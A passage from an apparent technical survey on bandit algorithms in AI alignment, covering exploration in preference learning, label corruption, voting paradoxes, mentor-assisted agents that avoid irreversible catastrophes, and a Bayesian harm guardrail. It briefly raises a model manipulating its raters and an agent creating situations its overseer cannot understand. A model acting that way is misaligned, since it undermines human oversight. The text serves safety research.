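Developers can also keep asking raters about responses from the current model. This lets them correct an overrated response, because the model starts to produce it often and raters reject it. But it doesn't reliably uncover a good response that the model almost never produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a single prompt with two responses. They analyse online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate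 reward model. For some starting models, there is a substantial chance that every policy online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\lambda)}$ rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best. That is about 134,000 rounds with λ = 0.01 and 36 billion with λ = 0.005.

Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the training objective, which pushes probability away from responses that the starting model tends to give. It works like the optimistic scores of upper confidence bounds. If an unusual response is good, the model earns a high reward, and if it is bad, the rater's choice corrects the estimate. After T comparisons, the best policy found during training falls short by at most about

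$$J_\lambda(\pi^*) - J_\lambda(\hat\pi) \lesssim K\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms of T. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible choice of data could cover them all. For one prompt with three responses, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 3 however rarely the starting model gives the good one, because data with equal numbers of each would cover everything.

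The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry raters, a set Π that contains the best policy, and a limit on how far any candidate's probabilities differ from the starting model's. It also assumes that the developers can solve a hard optimisation problem in every round. The factor K grows like $e^{2R}$, where R is the range of the rewards, which reflects the difficulty of learning from very reliable raters. For a range of 3, $e^{2R}$ alone is about 400. Xie and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees for this kind of rater have a similar factor.

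A language model has far more than three possible responses to each prompt, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is manageable only if good policies resemble one another. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that when policies are linear in d features, active exploration gets within ε of the best policy with batches of about d/ε² comparisons, however poor the initial coverage.

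### How much exploration saves

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested several ways of choosing which two responses a rater compares. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 candidate responses, and the agent picked two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human choices simulated the rater. The agent updated its own reward model after every 32 choices by the rater. To measure uncertainty, it used ten small networks that started from different random values, so their predictions differed where data were scarce. At test time, the agent gave the response it rated highest out of 100, and the simulated rater compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

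| Method | How it picks the two responses |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random, as the language model produces them |
| Boltzmann | Mostly those with high estimated reward |
| Infomax | The pair whose result is most uncertain across the ten networks |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two networks drawn at random |

Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what the passive method achieved with 30,000 comparisons while using about a tenth as many. Thompson sampling never requests feedback in the bandit alignment problem, but here it has to, so it only needs to pick useful pairs. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about responses that were already clearly poor, the fault Russo and Van Roy described in their shop example.

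The language model itself never changed in that experiment. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters, Google's Gemma, on up to 200,000 prompts. They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collected every choice before training began.
- Periodic training retrained the model from its starting point after every 25,600 choices.
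- Online training updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed exploration also used 100 small networks to pick, from 16 responses, the pair with the most uncertain result.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. One prompt asked whether a sentence was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

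The method is closer to infomax, since it ignores what a pair costs and whether the answer would change the model's behaviour. It doesn't minimise an information ratio, despite its name. It may avoid infomax's late decline because its 16 candidates come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor. The experiment partly fills a gap that Jeon and Van Roy left by showing that small networks added to a large model can represent uncertainty well enough to guide the choice of questions.

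Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would improve a model as much as a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. The projection extends a curve fitted to offline training to 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts, so the tenfold gain is much better supported. A simulator made all the choices and judged the final responses. Real raters get tired, disagree and change their minds, which might reduce the gain.

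Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers that combine the two fields in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*. Much of the alignment work they cover uses bandit methods to choose which comparisons are worth asking raters to make. They warn that unrestrained exploration can destabilise training and that results are sensitive to details such as reward scale.

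Exploration can also target the reward model's mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains one language model to write a response and a second to write an alternative on which several reward models disagree. The first model learns to write responses that make such disagreement hard to produce. In small experiments with a simulated rater, the trained pair produced more comparisons that the reward models got wrong. People could then label these comparisons. The method misses any error that all the reward models share.

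### Rounds, continuous updates and automatic checks

Some companies already retrain their models periodically on new feedback. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic updated its models about once a week with fresh comparisons. Cursor updates Composer on a five-hour cycle. A company that already retrains in rounds would gain less than the tenfold figure from switching to continuous exploration, because periodic training also beat offline training in Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

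Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers and code with tests. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with such checks for reasoning tasks and a learned preference model for more open-ended requests. Leading laboratories seldom publish how much of their training uses each kind of reward.

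With an automatic check, a bandit agent can ask about every response it writes, because each question takes almost no time or effort. But someone still has to decide what the check should measure. A program can pass all its tests and still be impossible for a colleague to maintain, and there is no comparable test for whether advice is tactful.

### Choosing a response at the time of use

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, sample several responses to each prompt and use what it has learned about people's preferences to pick one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study when this can work if the reward must be learned from scratch. In their setting, the learner sees example prompts, each with several responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and must then pick an acceptable response to a new prompt.

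Recognising an acceptable response is usually harder than sampling one. If at least one response in ten is acceptable, 47 samples will include an acceptable one more than 99 per cent of the time. How hard it is to recognise depends on how varied the possible rewards are, which Hanneke and colleagues measure with the "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of response pairs for which every pattern of winners is possible, where the winner of each pair is acceptable and the other response is not.

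Suppose the learner knows that people accept any response below some unknown length. A long response is then never acceptable when a shorter one isn't, so the dimension is 0 and the learner can pick the shortest. If the learner doesn't know whether people want responses below or above some length, but the direction is always the same, the dimension is 1, and one pair with a clear winner is enough to learn the direction. If any response to any possible prompt could be acceptable or unacceptable regardless of the others, the dimension is infinite, and no amount of data about old prompts would help with new ones.

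Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the dimension is finite. Their method learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the samples. The theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the true reward is among those the learner considers.

### Flipped and corrupted choices

Real labels contain errors, and some kinds do more damage than others. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, study two of them. In one, a privacy mechanism flips each choice at random with a known probability, so that nobody can be sure what a particular rater chose. In the other, a share α of the choices comes from an unknown source that may be hostile. If the corruption happens before the random flips, the shortfall of offline training is at most of order

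$$\kappa\left(c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \alpha\right),$$

where κ measures how well the data cover the best policy and c depends on the rate of flipping. If a quarter of the choices are flipped, c is 2 and the developers need four times as many comparisons. At 40 per cent, c is 5 and they need 25 times as many.

More data can't remove the term α, because corrupted choices may all favour the same response. Suppose 52 per cent of people prefer response B to response A. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, B still wins 51 per cent of the time, and with enough data the developers can tell that it is better. If 5 per cent of the labels are instead replaced with votes for A, B wins only 49.4 per cent of the time, however many labels the developers collect. Corruption is worse if it happens after the flips, because correcting for the flips magnifies it. The second term then becomes cα.

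Weng and colleagues prove similar bounds for online training, with coverability in place of coverage. For 5 per cent corruption, the corruption term in their bound is 0.05, compared with √0.05, or about 0.22, in the best earlier result. The bounds assume that the corruption doesn't depend on the other data, so they don't cover a model that learns to manipulate its raters.

### When no response is best

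Raters can also disagree because they want different things. When asked the same question twice, the simulated rater in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment gave the same answer only about 62 per cent of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute most of this variation to differences between people, since one person is unlikely to answer the same question inconsistently.

Such differences can mean that no response is best for the group. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poem, and it can reply with blunt criticism, gentle encouragement or a question about what the writer intended. Three people rank the replies.

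| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Blunt | Gentle | Question |
| Ben | Gentle | Question | Blunt |
| Chloe | Question | Blunt | Gentle |

Ana and Chloe prefer the blunt reply to the gentle one. Ana and Ben prefer the gentle reply to the question. Ben and Chloe prefer the question to the blunt reply. Each reply loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

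A response that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. There is none here, so regret against the best arm is undefined. A Bradley–Terry model can only give all three responses the same reward. It therefore predicts an even split for every pair, but every pair splits two to one, and more data will not improve the fit.

One alternative is the Borda winner, the response with the best average chance of beating an opponent picked at random. All three replies tie in this example, but in others the Borda winner can lose to a response that beats every other. Suppose three people have Ana's ranking and two have Ben's. The blunt reply beats each of the others by three to two, so it averages 60 per cent. The gentle reply loses to the blunt one, but everyone prefers it to the question, so it averages 70 per cent and is the Borda winner. If the list contained four copies of the blunt reply, each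 copy would average 54 per cent and the gentle reply 52 per cent, so the blunt reply would win. Language models produce many near-copies of the same response, so the Borda winner can depend on how many copies of each response are in the list.

Dudík and colleagues propose the von Neumann winner, a single response or random mixture of responses that has at least an even chance against any single response. In the three-person cycle, it gives each reply a third of the time. Against the blunt reply, the mixture wins 1/2, 1/3 or 2/3 of the time depending on which reply it draws, and 1/2 on average. John von Neumann's theorem about two-player games guarantees that a von Neumann winner exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is that response. Adding copies of a response makes no difference.

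This also gives a workable definition of regret, based on how much more often some fixed policy would have beaten the two responses the agent showed. Dudík and colleagues achieve low regret by running two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, but this takes too much computation when there are many policies.

### How far training can fall short of average welfare

Comparisons show which response a person prefers but give only indirect evidence of how much they care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost as a result. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and makes choices with Boltzmann reliability β. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion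 of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility they could have had.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. To see why, let β be 5 and suppose a fifth of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority choose the special response 99 per cent of the time, while the majority, who care little, choose against it 62 per cent of the time. It therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons and looks like all the others. Its average utility is 0.2, and theirs is 0.08.

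The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, for the same reason that errors were useful in hidden-utility bandits. Several comparisons from each person could in principle reveal the passionate minority. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to any method, including the standard ones, that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Its fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most about β²/4. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

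| Response | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the starting model almost never produces C. The reward model then ranks B above A because B beats C slightly more often than A does, even though 71 per cent of people would choose A over B. Since the penalty keeps the trained model away from C, it mostly produces B, and people get less than a sixth of the utility they would get from A.

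Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by searching for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in direct comparison. Such a policy is a von Neumann winner among the policies close to the starting model. The method would favour A in the table. Gölz and colleagues prove that it meets the best possible bound regardless of the penalty or which pairs people compare.

These worst cases don't show how much welfare deployed models lose. Average utility is also a modest goal. It assumes that utility can be compared between people, and a policy with a high average can still serve some people very badly. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same fitting method, so its top model may not give users the most value on average.

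### What a single rating misses

A contextual bandit treats each prompt as independent of earlier responses, but in a conversation each response affects what comes next. Suppose a direct answer to a vague request is worth 0.6 to the user, while a clarifying question is worth 0.2 by itself but leads to an answer worth 0.9. A rater who sees one response at a time will prefer the direct answer, and the model will learn not to ask clarifying questions. Dwaracherla and colleagues leave this problem open. Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a second learned model that predicts the value of what will follow.

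When a model uses tools, feedback may come only after dozens of steps. If an agent searches for flights, compares prices, fills in a form and books the wrong date, one bad rating doesn't show which step was wrong. Chen and colleagues list this delay, and the difficulty of assigning credit to individual steps, among the main unsolved problems in tool use. Xie and colleagues' theorem covers responses built over many steps, but only if each step has a predictable result. That condition holds when a model adds words to a text, but not when it sends a request to a website that may have changed.

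Some consequences of a response appear only after people rate it. A user may rate a confident investment plan highly and lose money on it a year later, or like code that fails when many people first use it. Asking more raters at the time would not reveal these problems. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for unaided people as responses grow more complex. They suggest that AI systems could help by explaining why one response is better, with people checking the explanation.

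## Irreversible mistakes: asking a mentor before acting

In most of the models so far, a bad choice does limited damage. The arms stay the same after a wrong pull, and a rater who rejects a bad draft can read another. But a surgical robot that kills a patient can't make up for it by operating well on the next one. Low regret gives little protection against such mistakes, and an agent that learns by trying everything will eventually make them.

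### What low regret allows

Suppose each unit of regret is one expected catastrophe. An agent with regret of √T may then cause 100 catastrophes in 10,000 rounds. This is a success by the usual standard, because the average number per round goes to zero as the horizon grows. At a steady risk of 1 per cent per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 10,000 rounds is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. To keep the total risk near 1 per cent, the agent must keep the average risk per round near one in a million.

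Trial and error can't achieve this even with two actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 in every later round and Hell gives 0. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent could try each action once and lose at most 1. Here the first choice can't be undone. Whatever rule the agent follows, it goes to Hell with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two possible worlds, so its worst-case regret is at least about T/2.

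Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that it starts afresh after every attempt. Others compare the agent's performance only with the best it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell does perfectly, because no action there would earn more reward.

Even that lenient standard is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent eventually meets this standard in every environment a computer could simulate, then with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever.

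To see why, suppose the agent has tried something 1,000 times without benefit and gives it up for good. In one possible environment that fits everything the agent has seen, the next try would have brought maximum reward for ever. An agent that does well in every environment therefore never gives up on anything. If one of the things it keeps trying has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000.

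An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior can decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. Its safety then depends on its prior, unless it gets help from someone who already knows what to avoid.

### Asking instead of trying

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a description x of its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs over all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, so the agent tries to maximise

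$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would get through all the rounds safely with probability 0.999 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.049.

The agent never sees a payoff, just as someone who crosses a road safely doesn't find out how likely an accident was. Questions carry no penalty, unlike in the bandit alignment problem, but as the horizon grows, the agent must ask in a shrinking share of rounds and its total regret must shrink towards zero. Risk already taken still counts towards that total, so an agent that will run for longer has to be more careful from the start.

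What the mentor does in one situation is useful only if it says something about others. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". With $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action in situation x, they require that for any two situations x and x′,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do here and doing what the mentor did in the other situation. The right side is the distance between the two situations, multiplied by a constant L. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from the other situation adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

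Whether this assumption is plausible depends on how the description represents a situation. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, usually need the same treatment. But if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only the width would break the assumption. A suitable description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to measure how far its current situation is from the nearest relevant case, but it doesn't need to know L or the full description.

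### When a few questions are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make the agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a mentor who would never cause one.

For example, suppose the situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and L = 1. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky. A separate coin toss decides which is which in each section, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.

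Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 of the 10,000 sections unexplored. In those sections it can only guess, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000. The agent could be safe by asking once in every section, which would take 10,000 questions. The proof rules this out by adding sections as the horizon grows, so that they always far outnumber the questions.

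The construction works because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed if it knows a set of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor is a driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some unknown distance. Any such driver who brakes at 40 metres also brakes at 20, so a few observations rule out many possible policies. The usual measure of a set's simplicity is its VC dimension, which is 1 for these drivers' policies. It is the largest number of situations in which the policies in the set could produce every pattern of yes-or-no choices.

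A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are partly random, so that no small group of them comes up far too often. An opponent who can place each obstacle exactly where the agent is most unsure breaks this condition. Even against such an opponent, the agent can succeed if the policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner. For the drivers this number is infinite, because the opponent can keep halving the range of distances still in doubt. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can still succeed with some sets of policies that have a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension. They leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

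The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole set, and gives them equal weights. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a candidate at random in proportion to the weights and notes which action that candidate proposes.
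3. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If the situation is close enough, the agent takes the action too. If not, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

Suppose the agent sees an obstacle 25 metres ahead and the drawn candidate proposes to keep driving. If the closest case in which the mentor kept driving was at 60 metres, the agent asks the mentor.

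The weights limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the similarity check limits how much risk each difference adds. When situations are one-dimensional, the regret over $T$ rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{5/6}$. For a million rounds, that gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Earning reward without falling into traps

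That model measures only safety, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. In the paper that describes Heaven or Hell, Plaut and colleagues extend it to agents that should also earn reward and whose actions affect the situations they face next. In this extension, the agent and the mentor start from the same state, but each one's later states depend on its own actions. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

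The proof has three steps, called reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The proof starts from a method that predicts the mentor's action and learns the right answer after every round. Suppose this method makes at most 5 mistakes. If it learns the answer in only one round in 100, chosen at random, it makes at most 5 × 100 = 500 mistakes on average.

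Adding the similarity check turns this into a method for avoiding catastrophe. If L is 1 and the agent never relies on a case more than 0.00002 away, 500 mistakes add at most 500 × 0.00002 = 0.01 to the total risk.

The last step uses the same algorithm. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Some of these functions score an action by the states it is likely to lead to. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of them must therefore visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. Over T rounds, its lost reward is at most about T times the bound on its extra risk. With a bound of 0.01 and a million rounds, the loss is at most about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

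Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of sublinear regret for problems with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The number of questions is sublinear too, but only just. If a state has n dimensions, both grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The agent has to ask about every region of the space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 100 regions in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

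| Dimensions (n) | Share of a million rounds in which the agent asks | Rounds needed before it asks in only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same rate, so it guarantees practically nothing with ten dimensions and a million rounds. A single camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. It would also need a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built yet.

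### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. The agent can decline to act when its situation seems unfamiliar, and otherwise learns from its own results. This fails if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to discover where acting is worthwhile. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, Plaut's method has sublinear expected regret. The bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions, so it is most useful when there are few.

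This works only if abstaining is safe. A trading program can decline a trade, but a self-driving car that does nothing at motorway speed will crash.

### Cautious agents that reason about hypotheses

The similarity-based methods avoid Bayesian inference, which takes too much computation in complex environments. But a Bayesian agent has hypotheses about how the world works, so it can foresee a danger unlike any it has encountered.

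*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that such an agent can also learn to do much better than its mentor. For this result, the mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, which Kosoy calls entering a trap, and must have at least some minimum probability of taking a best action in every state.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the world works and what the mentor does. It draws one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, the agent lets the mentor act instead and watches. It permanently drops hypotheses that become improbable enough.

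Suppose there are two buttons. Button A is safe and earns 0.5. There are two hypotheses about button B, which start out equally likely. Under the first, B is a trap and the mentor never presses it. Under the second, B is safe and earns 1, and the mentor presses it 10 per cent of the time.

Whenever the agent wants to press B, it lets the mentor choose, so it can learn whether B is a trap without pressing it first. If the mentor presses B once, the first hypothesis is false and the agent can press B itself from then on. It then earns 1 per round, while the mentor averages 0.55. If the mentor presses A 44 times in a row, the probability of the second hypothesis drops below 1 per cent, and an agent that discards hypotheses below that threshold stays with A.

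Kosoy measures the horizon by how heavily the agent discounts the future. For an effective horizon of H rounds, regret grows like $H^{3/4}$ and the number of handovers to the mentor grows like $H^{1/4}$. For 10,000 rounds, these terms are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are large and grow roughly like $N^{3/2}$ for N hypotheses, so a hundred times as many hypotheses make both bounds about a thousand times larger. The result also covers only worlds with finitely many states.

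Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a much larger class of worlds. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
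| Posterior probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Value of the bold plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value of the careful plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and picks the bold plan, whose worst case under those models is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it considers all three and picks the careful plan. An agent that maximised the average would pick the bold plan in either case.

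Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also has a mentor. The agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero, the agent lets the mentor act. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks it for help.

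The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions that earn 1 and 1/2, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long any of this takes.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

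The proof uses a "doom" model that matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward afterwards, so no evidence from before the event can count against it. If β is high enough to keep this model on the agent's list, any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the doom model. If that prior is one in a million, the agent needs β = 0.99999999 to keep the risk at 1 per cent.

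The theorem does not distinguish between good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every simple unprecedented disaster would probably also avoid simple unprecedented benefits, unless the mentor caused them.

### A guardrail based on the most worrying plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail separate from the agent. The guardrail estimates the chance of harm from each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

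The guardrail may have several theories that fit the evidence equally well, though only one is right. If it averages their estimates of harm, the wrong theories can outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate is safe, but it lets any far-fetched theory block every action. The guardrail therefore picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction.

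Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.9 and gives a 1 per cent chance of harm, while theory B has a posterior of 0.1 and gives a 50 per cent chance. The posterior-weighted average is 5.9 per cent. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm and uses the estimate from the theory with the larger product. The products are 0.009 for A and 0.05 for B, so it uses B's estimate of 50 per cent. If further evidence lowers B's posterior to 0.01 and raises A's to 0.99, the products become 0.0099 for A and 0.005 for B, and the guardrail uses A's estimate of 1 per cent.

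When the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the estimate is eventually at least as high as the true chance of harm. As with the other Bayesian methods, the prior must give the true theory some weight. The theorem gives no bound on how many observations this takes. If B were true in the example but A had more weight by chance, the guardrail would accept an action with an even chance of causing harm. For observations that depend on one another, the bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

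The guardrail also needs information about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that information to future work. In terms of the bandit alignment problem, somebody would still have to reveal part of θ.

### When the agent understands more than the mentor

The guarantees based on local generalization only ensure that the agent does about as well as the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time, an agent with no regret may do so too. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and should perhaps be avoided if no such mentor exists. Surgeons and drivers can fill this role in their own fields, but perhaps nobody could for an agent that designs new organisms.

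An agent can also create situations that its mentor doesn't understand. Suppose it redesigns the controls of a power grid and then, during a fault, hands over to an engineer who has never seen the new design. Habits that were safe on the old grid may be unsafe on the new one. An agent that closely imitates its mentor would seldom cause this problem, because it visits much the same states as the mentor would, and the engineer wouldn't have built that grid. But such an agent offers little more than the engineer's own skill, so its main benefit is saving the engineer time.

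Kosoy's result is the best answer to this limitation. The mentor needs to know enough to avoid traps, and the agent can find the best safe actions itself. The mentor still has to take a best action occasionally, which is hard to guarantee when the best action is beyond human ability. In the two-button example, 44 handovers were enough because the mentor would press a safe B one time in ten. If that chance were one in a million, the agent would need about 4.6 million. Dividing the work into small steps would help, since a person might take any one of them, but the mentor would then have to avoid steps that lead to a trap only much later.

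Kosoy's agent also knows the reward for each state, so it needs the mentor only to learn about the world. The pessimistic agent sees its rewards too. An agent that didn't know what people value would have to learn that from people as well, and without other evidence it couldn't tell which departures from the mentor's behaviour were improvements.

With a very capable agent, it may be safer for the mentor to act in the agent's place than to approve or veto its plans, as the human does in the off-switch game. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated and unfamiliar for them to take, even if they couldn't recognise it as dangerous. For example, a chemist who would never think of a certain 1,000-step synthesis might approve it if an agent proposed it. When the mentor acts instead, the agent gives up any plan that no mentor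 would have carried out, including good ones.

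## Robust bandits: when the world is not among the agent's hypotheses

The guarantees for Kosoy's delegating agent and for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent hold only if one of the agent's hypotheses about the world is true, a condition called "realizability". Jeon and Van Roy's regret bound also depends on realizability, because their agent assumes that every arm has a fixed success rate. This may well be true of a slot machine but is seldom true of people or other machines.

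### Two players who try to predict each other

Suppose Alice and Bob each put a coin on the table in every round. Alice earns 1 if the coins show the same side, and Bob earns 1 if they differ. Alice assumes that Bob shows heads with some fixed probability. She counts his past choices and shows the side he has shown more often, or heads if there is a tie. Bob knows her method and always shows the side she doesn't.

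Bob's coins then alternate between tails and heads. Alice's estimate of his probability of heads settles at 1/2, so she expects to win half the rounds, but she never wins. She would have earned about 500 over 1,000 rounds by tossing her coin. More data will not help her, because none of her hypotheses allows Bob's choice to depend on hers.

Alice could add the hypothesis that Bob predicts her, but Bob might also predict what she does next. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the general difficulty. Suppose each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, in which case at least one player faces an opponent they have not allowed for. For example, if H contains only players who never change their behaviour, anyone who learns from experience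 is outside it. Adding simple learners to H may not solve the problem, since a player who can work out which simple learner they face may have to be more complex than any of them, and so still be outside H.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad and natural class of strategies that includes the strategy of an agent that learns using that class. In the coin game, both players can avoid the problem by tossing their coins, but no general solution is known. Kosoy and Pathak consider the problem open despite recent progress with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

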